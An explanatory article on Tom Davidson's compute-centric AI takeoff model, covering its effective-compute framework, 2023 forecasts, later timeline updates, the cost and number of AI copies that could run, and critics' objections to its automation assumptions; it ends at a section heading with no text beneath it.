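# Tom Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model and the cost of running AI

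## What the model is and what it predicts

The Full Takeoff Model (FTM) is an economic simulation of how quickly AI could go from doing a modest share of the world's mental work to doing all of it. Tom Davidson designed it at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The research group Epoch AI coded it and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the public website, takeoffspeeds.com, where visitors can change the inputs and see how the forecast changes.

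In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how many years will pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. He called this period takeoff. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* used the word for a later period, from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, but Davidson thought that disagreements about speed were more about the years before AI reaches human level.

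A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that a worker does with the brain. This includes nearly all office work, as well as the part of a plumber's job that involves interpreting what the plumber sees. "Readily" means that firms would profit from handing the task to AI and could reorganise their work to do so within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they actually do. Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as driverless vehicles could be enough to reach a 5% threshold, and by the time AI reached 50%, it might already have transformed the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to labour, so 20% of that work is worth about $10 trillion a year.

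### Training, running and effective compute

Developers use computing power ("compute") to train an AI and to run it. Training is a large computation in which the developer feeds data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Running the AI means using the finished model. FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in a computation, and FLOP/s measures hardware speed in operations per second.

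The FTM grew out of Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, then projected when someone could afford that much as algorithms improved, hardware got cheaper and budgets grew. Bio Anchors mostly assumes these three trends will continue as they have in the past. Davidson instead used growth models from economics to make them respond to investment. He also added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves it, even before it reaches human level.

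Davidson combines hardware and algorithms into one measure, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms relative to those of 2020. If algorithms in 2025 get ten times as much out of each operation, one FLOP in 2025 is worth ten in 2020. The model's endpoint is AGI, which Davidson defines as an AI, or a collection of AIs, that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His best guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 1e36 FLOP (a 1 followed by 36 zeros). The largest training run he cites from the time used about 3e24 FLOP, roughly 300 billion times less.

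This way of counting makes the strong assumption that people could have trained AGI in 2020, given a few years to experiment and an enormous amount of hardware. It treats every later discovery as reducing the hardware needed. If AGI needs a different kind of idea, the model can't account for it.

### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson uses the effective FLOP gap to measure how much harder AGI is to develop than AI that can perform a fifth of the work. The gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train the less capable AI. His best guess is 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten), with anything from one to eight OOMs plausible.

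The evidence behind that guess is thin, and it yields different estimates. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times more training compute than GPT-2. Davidson supposed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or about 5 OOMs. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller estimate. In humans, a brain 10% bigger goes with about 5 extra IQ points, so a tenfold increase would, by what he calls heroic extrapolation, add about 120 points, surely enough to cross the gap. A model ten times bigger needs about 100 times more training compute, or 2 OOMs. Davidson also judged that 1e27 effective FLOP, roughly a 300-fold scale-up of the best AI of the day, would not be enough to perform 20% of tasks. If AGI takes 1e36, the gap must be under 9 OOMs.

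The weakness of the brain comparison is that it puts all ability on a single scale. AI could be much better at some tasks than others, so a fairly limited system might take over 20% of the work long before any system could do the rest. Davidson makes this point himself, and it is a good reason to prefer his 4 OOMs to the 2 implied by the brain comparison. However, companies find it hard to automate 20% of a job without redesigning the whole job, so AI good enough to do that 20% may be nearly good enough to do everything.

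### Performing a task and automating it

An AI can perform a task when it is capable enough, but it can automate the task only when enough copies can also run to replace everyone who does it now. AGI is defined by the tasks AI can perform, while the start and end of Davidson's takeoff are defined by the tasks it can automate. A company could in principle train AGI and still be unable to run enough copies to replace more than a few thousand people.

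### One step of the simulation

The FTM moves forward in small steps of time. Each begins with a multiplication:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

If algorithms are 1,000 times as efficient as in 2020, a dollar buys 1e18 FLOP, and the largest run costs $100 billion (all invented round numbers), that run uses 1e3 × 1e18 × 1e11 = 1e32 effective FLOP.

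The model then estimates what an AI trained with that much compute can do. In the best-guess scenario, an AI trained with 1e32 FLOP can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and one trained with 1e36 FLOP can perform all of them, and the model interpolates between these values. It then compares the AI's capabilities with the compute available for running AIs to calculate the share of tasks that AI can automate.

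Automation now feeds back into AI development, because AI workers raise the output of the whole economy and add to research on algorithms and chips. Their contribution multiplies with that of people, so if rising investment doubles the inputs to chip research and AI doubles them again, the total is four times what it was. More research improves software and raises FLOP per dollar. Davidson estimated from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar, while a doubling for software research yields only about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. A richer economy also spends more on training. Algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar and training spending have then all grown, so the model's next step starts with a larger product of the three.

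The model uses a cruder rule for human investment. Once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, the world "wakes up" and spending grows faster. For instance, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. Davidson calls these assumptions hacky, and they dated quickly. He guessed that the wake-up would happen around 2034, but in 2023 a reviewer at the blog Astral Codex Ten already thought that was far too conservative.

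### The 2023 forecasts

The simplest version of the forecast divides the gap in effective compute by its yearly growth rate. With no help from AI, Davidson expected effective compute in the largest training run to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year while that run's share of the world's chips was still rising, and by about 0.4 OOMs a year after that. At the average rate of about 0.5 OOMs a year, a gap of 4 OOMs takes about 8 years to cross.

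The full simulation adds bottlenecks that the toy version leaves out, which lengthens takeoff to about 12 years. It also accounts for AI doing some of the research, which speeds takeoff up by a factor of about 2.5 and brings the best-guess length down to 5 years.

Davidson and Epoch AI also ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, each drawing the inputs at random from their plausible ranges. The median takeoff fell to 2.9 years, partly because low training requirements rule out a wide gap, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. It also fell because many of the runs made AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy. A second analysis used a much lower median training requirement, about 1e31 FLOP, because many people thought 1e36 was too high.

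| Quantity | Median training requirement | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff, in years | about 1e36 FLOP | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Takeoff, in years | about 1e31 FLOP | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Year AI could automate all cognitive tasks | about 1e36 FLOP | 2030 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| Year AI could automate all cognitive tasks | about 1e31 FLOP | 2027 | 2034 | 2055 |

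The takeoff figures assume that full automation arrives by 2100. The 2043 median is ten years earlier than the Bio Anchors median, although both use the same distribution of training requirements. Most of the difference comes from AI's help with research and from larger budgets. Some comes from assuming that developers can make up for a smaller training run by using more computing power when they run the AI.

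In this model, widening the gap while holding the difficulty of AGI fixed makes takeoff last longer, but AGI still arrives earlier because AI reaches the 20% mark with less compute and so starts helping with research sooner.

In Davidson's sensitivity tests, takeoff speed depends most on the AGI training requirement and second most on the effective FLOP gap, which are two of the least certain quantities in the model. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten also suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs, perhaps without noticing, until the answer sounds reasonable, and the 2043 date did match popular opinion at the time. The reviewer was less cynical about the three-year takeoff because there was no popular opinion for it to match.

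Davidson adjusted the model's output to reach his own forecast. He lengthened takeoff somewhat because the FTM leaves out training data and delays in deploying AI. He also added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, in case progress comes in jumps. His own median was 3 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.3 years and a 90th percentile of 20 years, a wider spread than the model's.

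### Davidson's view in late 2026

Davidson has since become a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research group. He now works on whether AI could rapidly make itself smarter through better algorithms, without new chips. Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) covers this question. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that this kind of self-improvement would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years.

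Davidson's latest statement on timelines responds to a November 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded that AI research was much more likely to be fully automated soon than he had thought, and that progress was moderately more likely to then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He wrote that the second question "could still go either way", because a shortage of compute for experiments might cap the speed-up. He gave no median year. About a week later, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considered another objection, that many algorithms help only when training runs keep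 growing, which they could hardly do in an explosion driven by software alone. He judged the effect real but probably small.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI in 2027 that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. Davidson says he is less bullish than they are. Cotra, whose Bio Anchors supplied the FTM's training requirements, also reads the METR report as evidence of a dramatic speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

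These views can be compared only roughly with the 2023 table, because they concern AI research and the table concerns the whole economy. In the median Monte Carlo results, software doubles every 2.9 years a decade before full automation, every 2.4 years with five years to go, and every 1.2 years with two to go. The pace has therefore doubled a little more than two years before full automation. METR measured one company's overall progress, which is a different quantity, so this comparison can't be used to predict a date. But a twofold speed-up comes late in the model's takeoff, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 2043.

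### Why running costs matter

Suppose a company trains an AI that can do everything an accountant does, but running one copy takes $5,000 of hardware time an hour. At that price, accountants would keep their jobs. Or suppose each copy is cheap, but the world has only enough chips to run ten thousand of them. In both cases, the AI can do the work but can't automate much of it. The research feedback would also stall, because it requires many AI workers.

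The FTM checks for this at every step, and Davidson found that the compute for running AIs rarely limited automation. This is largely because he guessed that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 1e36 FLOP, while running one would take only about 1e16 FLOP/s. Hardware that could finish the training in a few months could then run an enormous number of copies. If running an AGI takes many orders of magnitude more than 1e16 FLOP/s, AI could be capable of every cognitive task years before there was enough compute to automate them all, and the takeoff times in the table would be too short.

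## What one AI costs to run, and how many copies could run

When Davidson counts the tasks that AI can perform, he ignores what the AI costs to run. He justifies this with a short calculation in the long version of the study, the *Takeoff speeds report*. A common median estimate is that the human brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s. An A100, then a standard AI chip, delivered about 1e14 FLOP/s and rented for about $1 an hour, so matching the brain would take ten chips and cost about $10 an hour. Davidson expected prices to keep falling, so he assumed that once AI can do a task, it will do it more cheaply than a person.

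The FTM assumes a more expensive AI. Its runtime requirement for AGI is about 1e16 FLOP/s with 2020 algorithms, and the default on takeoffspeeds.com is 1.67e16. At the same chip price, running this AI would cost between $100 and $167 an hour, which is more than most professionals earn. Davidson isn't consistent about the requirement. He treats 1e16 as a deliberately high guess in one passage, but six pages later he gives a central estimate of 1e17, which would cost $1,000 an hour.

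The argument therefore works only after running costs fall. To match an illustrative wage of $25 an hour, the cost must drop about 7-fold from $167, or 40-fold from $1,000. Davidson expected that once investors recognized AI's potential, FLOP per dollar would at first double about every 3 years and software efficiency about every 2.2 years. If both reduce running costs, the cost halves roughly every 15 months, so the 7-fold drop takes about 3.5 years and the 40-fold drop about 7. Those periods are short if full automation comes in 2043, but someone who in 2023 expected AGI by 2027 had much less reason to ignore the cost.

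Two things could make AI cheaper than these hourly rates suggest. First, AI doesn't need a brain-sized model for every task. A calculator does arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the brain's computing, and Davidson estimated that AI able to do the easiest 20% of tasks would need 1e15 FLOP/s, which would cost $10 an hour. Second, an hour of AI work may be worth more than an hour of human work. Davidson guessed that AGIs would be about 60 times as productive as people in research, because they could think faster, never sleep and all be copies of the best researcher. At $167 an hour, such an AGI would do an hour's worth of human research for less than $3. But there's little reason to expect the same productivity gain in a job like answering customers' calls.

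### Doubts about the brain estimate

Joe Carlsmith studied the brain figure for Open Philanthropy and summarised the results in Coefficient Giving's *new report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*. He thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 1e21. At the A100 price, 1e21 FLOP/s would cost $10 million an hour. Carlsmith warned that the science is very far from settled, so the figure of $10 an hour for 1e15 FLOP/s could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

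In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's study suggests the estimate may be too high. The reviewer distrusts comparisons between brains and artificial networks, and wouldn't be surprised if a network could match the brain with 1% as many synapses. The reviewer says this might be because artificial networks have less noise, run faster and learn by a different method. At 1%, running the equivalent of a brain would cost ten cents an hour if computing needs scale with the number of synapses, as Davidson assumes.

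*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives 75% odds that one high-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, assuming people have already spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient. This estimate seems much more optimistic than Davidson's partly because his 1e16 is for 2020 algorithms. Counting the software progress in his model removes some of the disagreement.

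### Counting the copies

A developer that has just trained an AGI can use the same hardware to run copies of it. Suppose training takes 1e36 FLOP and lasts 1e7 seconds, or about four months. The hardware must then do 1e29 effective FLOP/s. If each copy needs 1e16 FLOP/s, the hardware could run 1e13 copies. This matches the 10 trillion AGIs in Davidson's summary, more than a thousand for every person alive. With the website's default of 1.67e16 FLOP/s per copy, the hardware could run 6 trillion.

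The same two requirements also determine the price, if an operation costs as much in running as in training:

cost of one AGI-hour = training bill × 3,600 × runtime requirement ÷ training requirement

The table applies this to a training run that costs $10 billion (an illustrative sum), with the runtime requirement at 1e16 FLOP/s.

| Training requirement, in FLOP | Copies the training hardware could run | Cost of one AGI-hour |
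|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | 10 trillion | under a thousandth of a cent |
| 1e32 | 1 billion | 0.4 cents |
| 1e31 | 100 million | 4 cents |
| 1e28 | 100,000 | $36 |

In this model, AGI is cheap to run mostly because training it takes so much compute. By the time anyone can afford the 1e36 effective FLOP for training, chips and algorithms have improved so much that the 1e16 FLOP per second needed to run one copy is a trivial amount. AGI would not be cheap to run if training took only 1e28 FLOP. Davidson also warned that if training took less than that, there might be too few copies to speed up research much.

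This explains an early disagreement about the model. One critic imagined an AGI that needs 4,000 top-end chips at $25,000 each and does the work of ten outstanding people. The hardware would cost $100 million, or $10 million per person replaced, which is expensive. The reply was that, in the model's default settings, training an AGI costs about 13 orders of magnitude more than running one for a working year of 2,000 hours. Davidson expected training spending to reach at most roughly $1 trillion, about 1% of world output. If training costs that much, a working year of AGI costs about ten cents.

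The critic and Davidson nearly agree on how much computing an AGI needs. At A100 speeds, the critic's machine does 4e17 FLOP/s, or 4e16 for each person it replaces, which is only 2.4 times the website's default. They disagree about when AGI will arrive. The critic calculates its cost on 2023 hardware, while Davidson's model calculates it after the improvements that make a 1e36 FLOP training run affordable. The critic's case is therefore stronger if AGI arrives sooner.

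### Deriving the ratio from the size of the model

The 10 trillion figure combines separate guesses about training and running. But a bigger model costs more to train and more to run, so it is possible to derive the ratio from the model's size. The calculation needs five quantities:

- p is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- k is the number of operations per parameter in one pass through the model. Bio Anchors uses 1.5.
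- m is the number of pieces of training data per parameter. It is about 20 according to Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how best to divide compute between model size and data.
- h is the horizon length, which reflects how much the model must process before it is clear whether a change has improved it. The example below uses 3.
- T is the length of the training run in seconds, here 1e7.

One pass through the model takes kp operations. Training uses mp pieces of data and h passes for each. Learning from a pass requires a second, backward calculation that takes about twice as long, so the total is multiplied by 3:

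training FLOP = 3 × h × k × m × p²

If an AI working at human speed makes one pass a second, then:

running FLOP/s = k × p

The training hardware does 3hkmp²/T operations a second. Dividing by kp gives:

copies = 3 × h × m × p ÷ T

Training compute grows with the square of p, and the number of copies grows in proportion to p. A training run 100 times larger therefore produces a model 10 times larger, and the hardware that trained it can run 10 times as many copies. For a run of 1e29 FLOP, p is about 19 trillion. Each copy needs 2.9e13 FLOP/s, which costs 29 cents an hour at the A100 price, and the training hardware could run 346 million copies.

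For a run of 1e36 FLOP, the same formula gives about 9e16 FLOP/s per copy, close to Davidson's higher runtime estimate of 1e17, and 1.1 trillion copies. To get his 10 trillion copies at 1e16 each, h would have to be about 250 instead of 3. This is possible, and Davidson suggests long horizons as a reason AGI could be much harder to train without being harder to run. Still, his headline count is about ten times what the formula gives with short horizons.

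The shakiest assumption is that an AGI needs only one pass per second. Language models make a pass for every token (a word or part of a word) they write, and those that reason at length write many tokens. If an AGI needs 100 passes a second to keep up with a person, the number of copies falls from 346 million to 3.5 million and the price of running one rises from 29 cents to $29 an hour.

A smaller training requirement should usually mean a smaller model, which takes less compute to run. The notes that accompany the simulation's code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, describe scenarios for short and long timelines that change the training requirement and the effective FLOP gap. They don't mention changing the runtime requirement, which suggests that website users have to lower it themselves. With a training requirement of 3e29 and the runtime requirement left at 1.67e16, the training hardware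 can run only 1.8 million copies. The formula gives 600 million, each needing about 5e13 FLOP/s. Someone who thinks AGI is easy to train, and changes only that setting, could therefore see a shortage of copies that has little to do with their view.

### Do better algorithms make AI cheaper to run?

Davidson measures both the training and runtime requirements against 2020 algorithms. In counting copies, he therefore assumes that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed to run an AI as much as the compute needed to train it. He accepts in a footnote that a new algorithm might reduce training FLOP but not runtime FLOP, then sets the distinction aside.

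The number of copies that could run depends heavily on whether better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run an AI as well as to train it. Suppose that when AGI arrives, algorithms are 10,000 times as efficient for training as in 2020. The training run then takes 1e32 physical FLOP, and the hardware does 1e25 physical FLOP/s. For that hardware to run 10 trillion copies, each must need only 1e12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the estimate for the human brain. If algorithms haven't reduced the compute needed to run a copy, each still needs 1e16 FLOP/s and the hardware can run only 1 billion.

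The result is probably somewhere in between. A developer with a better algorithm can reach the same performance with a smaller model and less data. If both shrink by the same factor, cutting training compute 10,000-fold makes the model 100 times smaller, and the hardware can run 100 billion copies.

The historical evidence doesn't settle this. Davidson based his rate of software progress on image recognition, where OpenAI found that the compute needed to train a network to a fixed standard had halved every 16 months. He introduces this figure as a measure of training compute, then calls it runtime compute in the next sentence. Measurements on small systems may also be a poor guide to AGI. According to the reviewer, the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, saves about 150 times more training compute at 1e36 FLOP than at 1e24. There is no obvious reason for runtime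 compute to fall by the same amount.

Under Davidson's best guess, even the worst version of this problem leaves a billion AGIs, which is still a lot. With a lower training requirement of 1e31 FLOP, the same 10,000-fold gain with no saving in running costs would reduce the number of copies from 100 million to 10,000.

### Comparing the cost of a finished job

An hourly price for computing is hard to compare with a wage, because an AI may need more or less time than a person for the same job. Comparing the cost of the finished job avoids this problem. To use invented figures, if an AI reviews a long contract for $5 and a lawyer who costs $100 an hour would need eight hours, the AI is 160 times cheaper. If the lawyer needs only one hour, the AI is still 20 times cheaper.

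A price per job also gives a rough check on the FTM's runtime requirement. At the A100 price, $5 buys about 1.8e18 operations. Over the lawyer's eight hours, that averages about 6e13 FLOP/s, about 270 times less than the website's default. A proper check would have to account for the seller's margin or subsidy and for newer chips, which do more operations per dollar. It would also have to account for better algorithms, because the default assumes 2020 algorithms.

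The saving shrinks when people have to supervise the AI. For example, a software project might take five engineers a year, at $200,000 each, for a total of $1 million. With AI, one engineer could finish it in six months and spend $100,000 on computing. The computing costs a tenth of the original total, but the engineer's pay adds another $100,000, so the project costs a fifth as much as before.

Davidson's $10 an hour covers only computing. Supervision, checking and failed attempts add to the cost, and cheaper chips do little to reduce the part spent on people's time.

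### When everyone wants the same chips

The A100 price comes from a time when AI did very little of the world's work. Davidson noted that if AIs were adding trillions of dollars to the economy, demand for chips could push prices back up. He hadn't analysed the size of the effect, but said it would depend on how quickly manufacturers could make more chips.

Suppose better software lets an AGI run on two A100s. If each chip rents for $1 an hour, the AGI costs $2 an hour to run. But if employers would pay $50 an hour for the same work and chips are scarce, they will bid up the rent towards $25 an hour per chip. AI labour would then cost almost as much as human labour, however cheap the chips were to make, and chip owners would keep the extra rent. The $10-an-hour calculation leaves this out because it uses a fixed rental price. Davidson concluded that the supply of chips would be the main limit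 on how many AIs could run in that case.

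## How the supply of running AIs limits automation

The supply of chips limits how many AIs can run, so in the FTM an AI that can perform a task won't necessarily replace everyone who does it. Davidson sets two conditions for automating a task. A developer must have done a training run large enough to produce an AI that can perform it, and the world must have enough compute to run such AIs in place of everyone who does the task now.

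Checking the second condition requires four numbers: how many people do the task, how much compute is available for it, how much compute an AI needs to match one worker, and how much more productive the AI is for reasons such as never sleeping. Suppose a million people do a task, and matching one of them requires 1e15 FLOP/s. Automating the task then requires 1e21 FLOP/s. If each AI is 60 times as productive as a person, which is Davidson's guess for research, the requirement falls to about 1.7e19 FLOP/s.

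### Dividing the world's compute

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out production functions, formulas that calculate output from inputs, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital (machines and equipment), human labour, effective compute and the current level of automation. Their outputs determine the levels of capital, compute and automation in the next step.

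After the world wakes up to AI, the share of global compute that runs AIs for software research rises quickly to a cap. The cap is about 20% in Davidson's summary and about 10% in the longer version of the study. A few years after wake-up, the largest training run uses roughly another 10% of global compute. Hardware research also gets a growing share, and goods and services get the rest.

Davidson estimated that tens of thousands of people worked on software for the most advanced AI, and a fifth of the world's compute is a lot for such a small profession. The simulation, however, starts with 1.6 million people in software research and 16 million in hardware research, and Davidson admits that both figures are 10 to 100 times too high. He multiplied the world's population by each field's share of world spending, which ignores how well researchers are paid. The error makes research look harder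 to automate than it is, so correcting it would strengthen his argument.

The copy counts in the previous section cover only the hardware used for training. If that hardware is a tenth of the world's compute, the world could run ten times as many copies. In Davidson's best-guess case, that means 100 trillion AGIs, of which 20 trillion could work on software.

In the FTM, AI speeds up chip production only as much as it speeds up the whole economy. If automation raises world economic growth from 3% to 5% a year, growth in spending on chips rises from 22% to 24%. Davidson calls this assumption conservative, because companies short of chips would probably use AI on chip factories first.

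### How much output automation adds

If AI automates a share x of all tasks, people move to the rest, so their output on each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1−x). If AIs produce as much on each automated task as people do on each remaining one, total output rises by the same factor, so automating half of all tasks doubles it.

AIs could soon produce much more per task than people, because there could be many more of them. The tasks that people still do then hold back total output. With unlimited AIs on the automated tasks, the gain is:

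maximum gain = 1/(1−x)^(1 + 1/−ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) describes how well extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. At ρ = 1, the tasks are perfect substitutes. As ρ falls, they become harder to substitute, until the scarcest one determines total output. Davidson chose −0.5, based on evidence he considers only weakly relevant. This value makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks then raises output by a factor of 1.25 to 1.95, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64.

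The number of copies determines where in this range the gain falls. Let m be AI output on each automated task divided by human output on each remaining task. The standard formula behind the model then gives:

gain = 1/(1−x) × [(1−x) + x × m^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With half of all tasks automated and ρ at −0.5, the results are:

| AI output per task, relative to people's | Gain in total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 times |
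| 4 | 3.6 times |
| 100 | 6.6 times |
| 10,000 | 7.8 times |

The first hundredfold increase in AI output more than triples the gain, but the next hundredfold increase raises it by less than a fifth. So while people still do half the work, trillions of copies are worth much less than one would expect from their number.

These formulas leave out capital, which the FTM includes. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional machines or equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about 100-fold. The physical compute available for experiments limits software research.

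A simple calculation gives about the same speed-up from automation as the full simulation, a factor of 2.5. If the automated share, x, rises steadily from 20% to 100% as developers cross the effective FLOP gap, and progress speeds up only by the minimum factor, 1/(1−x), crossing the gap takes 40% as long as it would without automation. The match is partly luck, because the full simulation also includes diminishing returns, capital and gains above the minimum. Still, it suggests that AI could shorten takeoff a lot even if there are only enough copies to keep up with people.

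A shortage of copies also matters less early in takeoff. In a version of the model without bottlenecks, AI's contribution to the growth of research inputs is the share of tasks automated multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows 100% a year and human input to software research grows 25%, AI becomes the larger contributor once it has automated about a quarter of the tasks. For spending on chips, the threshold is about 45%. Davidson expected bottlenecks to raise both thresholds.

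### When runtime compute becomes a bottleneck

Davidson claims that runtime compute is "rarely a bottleneck to automation". To test this, suppose 3 billion people work and AI can do half of their work. Replacing that half takes 1.5 billion worker-equivalents, meaning AIs that each do as much as one person. Ten trillion copies would be far more than enough. But by the formula based on model size, a 1e29 FLOP training run leaves enough hardware for only 346 million copies, about a quarter of the number needed.

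Doubling output takes even more AI labor, because once all 3 billion people have moved to the other half of the tasks, AI needs to supply 3 billion worker-equivalents to match their labor. With only 1.5 billion, some people would be more productive staying on the tasks that AI can perform, and output would rise by half.

However, the 346 million copies use only the training hardware. If that is a tenth of the world's compute, the world could run about 3.5 billion. Easier tasks also need smaller AIs. Davidson's central estimates are that running AGI takes 1e17 FLOP/s and running AI for the easiest 20% of tasks takes 1e15. If the other tasks are spread around these points as in the simulation's code, an AI doing work in the easier half needs on average about 50 times less compute than AGI. The average over all tasks is only about 5 times less than AGI, because the hardest tasks account for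 most of the compute.

The shortage is therefore most likely near the end of takeoff. Suppose each AGI needs 100 passes through the model per second instead of one, so that the world can run only 35 million AGIs. The same compute could run about 1.7 billion of the smaller AIs that do the easier half of the work, enough to replace the people doing that half. But it could supply only about 190 million worker-equivalents across all tasks, a sixteenth of the number needed to replace everyone. AI would be able to do all the work, but people would keep doing much of it until there were more chips or better algorithms.

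The same method gives a rough threshold for Davidson's claim. If each AGI takes 1e16 FLOP/s to run and the training run uses a tenth of the world's compute, there is too little compute to automate the whole economy when training AGI takes less than about 6e30 FLOP. His best guess for the training requirement, 1e36 FLOP, is far above this. But the median in his second Monte Carlo analysis was about 1e31 FLOP, so in many of those scenarios the claim holds only if the runtime requirement is also lower.

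Research needs far fewer copies. In the longer study, Davidson estimated how quickly AGIs could double the efficiency of software. He assumed that a doubling takes 20,000 good researchers two years, or 40,000 researcher-years, and that it would take 100 times as much effort, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time AGI arrives. If training took 1e32 FLOP and the developer used a tenth of its training hardware for research, it could run 100 million AGIs. They would double software efficiency in about two weeks if experiments didn't slow them down.

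With a training requirement of 1e28, the same share of hardware runs only 10,000 AGIs, which would need 400 years, or about 7 if each is 60 times as productive as a person. This is why Davidson makes an exception for training requirements below 1e28. His warning may be too strong, though, because AGI that is this easy to train would probably arrive before software research became 100 times harder. For hardware research, he suggests a higher threshold of 1e31 but marks it as unconfirmed.

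One early user of the website, who had already forecast AGI for around 2028, preferred settings between these extremes. They lowered the training requirement to 3e29 and the effective FLOP gap from 10,000 to 100, and doubled the returns to software research. In the resulting simulation, AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with explosive growth in mid-2028.

At the default runtime requirement, these settings allow only 1.8 million AGIs on the training hardware, or about 18 million worldwide if that hardware is a tenth of the world's compute. That is far too few to run the economy, but a fifth of the 18 million would be 3.6 million, many times the number of people in AI software research. Research could therefore speed up while there was still too little compute to automate most other jobs. Better software would then let the same chips run more copies.

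### Objections to the automation step

One critic examined how the model's code decides which tasks AI can do first. A single formula uses the effective FLOP gap to set the requirements for every level of automation, including those below 20%. As a result, raising the requirement for the hardest tasks can lower it for the easiest ones, for no obvious reason. If the AGI training requirement rises from 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP while the requirement for 20% of tasks stays at 1e32, the requirement for 5% of tasks falls from about 4e30 to 3e29. The model's "wake-up", when AI investment starts growing faster, then comes about 2.5 years earlier.

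The critic rewrote the formula so that the easy tasks stayed where they were. With the same inputs, takeoff then lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson responded that if tasks cluster closely above the 20% mark, they probably cluster closely below it too. This is reasonable for someone with only a general sense of how widely tasks vary in difficulty, but it doesn't help someone whose evidence is only about the hardest tasks.

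The critic also objected to treating the inputs as independent. If companies struggle to fit AI into their work, takeoff could be slow, tasks could be harder to substitute for one another, and only AIs that are cheap to run might find buyers. To represent this, the critic widened the effective FLOP gap and changed other inputs, including lowering ρ for research to −1.25. AGI then arrived later, although widening the gap alone makes it arrive earlier. With ρ at −1.25, automating half of research makes it at most 3.5 times as fast, no matter how many copies of the AI run, compared with 8 times at Davidson's setting.

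Automation might also create new jobs that AI can't do. Davidson suggested representing these with a lower ρ and a training requirement that covers the new tasks. But the list of new tasks depends on how long AGI takes to arrive, so users would have to forecast its arrival before they could choose the inputs for the model's forecast. The critic thought it better to admit that the model doesn't fit a world where automation creates such jobs.

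Another reviewer challenged the minimum gain of 1/(1−x), because companies may automate a job with an AI that does it worse. In the reviewer's example, a bank pays a trader $100,000 a year to bring in $150,000. An algorithm that brings in $140,000 and needs no salary is more profitable, though it produces less. The formula suggests that the lower output makes little difference to the gain. If AI output per task is 7% below people's, automating half of all tasks multiplies total output by 1.93 instead of 2. AI output per task would have to be about 40% below people's for the gain to drop to 1.5.

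The reviewer's point about displaced workers is more serious. In the model, people move to other tasks immediately, but many telephone operators who lost their jobs to automation in the twentieth century ended up in lower-paid work, and some older ones stopped working. If half of the people whose tasks AI takes over never work again, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by 1.5, even if AI keeps pace with the people still working. Davidson agreed that his assumptions about economic growth were "aggressive and unrealistic". He doubted that they changed the forecast much, because the share of output invested in AI matters more than the size of the economy. But he accepted that delays could matter a lot if they postponed when investors wake up to AI's potential.

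The reviewer also thought the model overstated the value of adding researchers. In the FTM, research input is raised to the power 0.7, so ten times as many researchers do about five times as much useful work. The reviewer preferred a power closer to 0.1, which would make ten times as many researchers only 1.26 times as productive in total. This change alone moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to 2045. Davidson replied that part of the usual penalty for adding researchers arises because a growing field hires weaker ones, which doesn't happen with copies of one AI. A developer could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. These are good reasons to use a smaller penalty for AI than for people, though Davidson conceded that his might still be too small.

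### How later models treat running AIs

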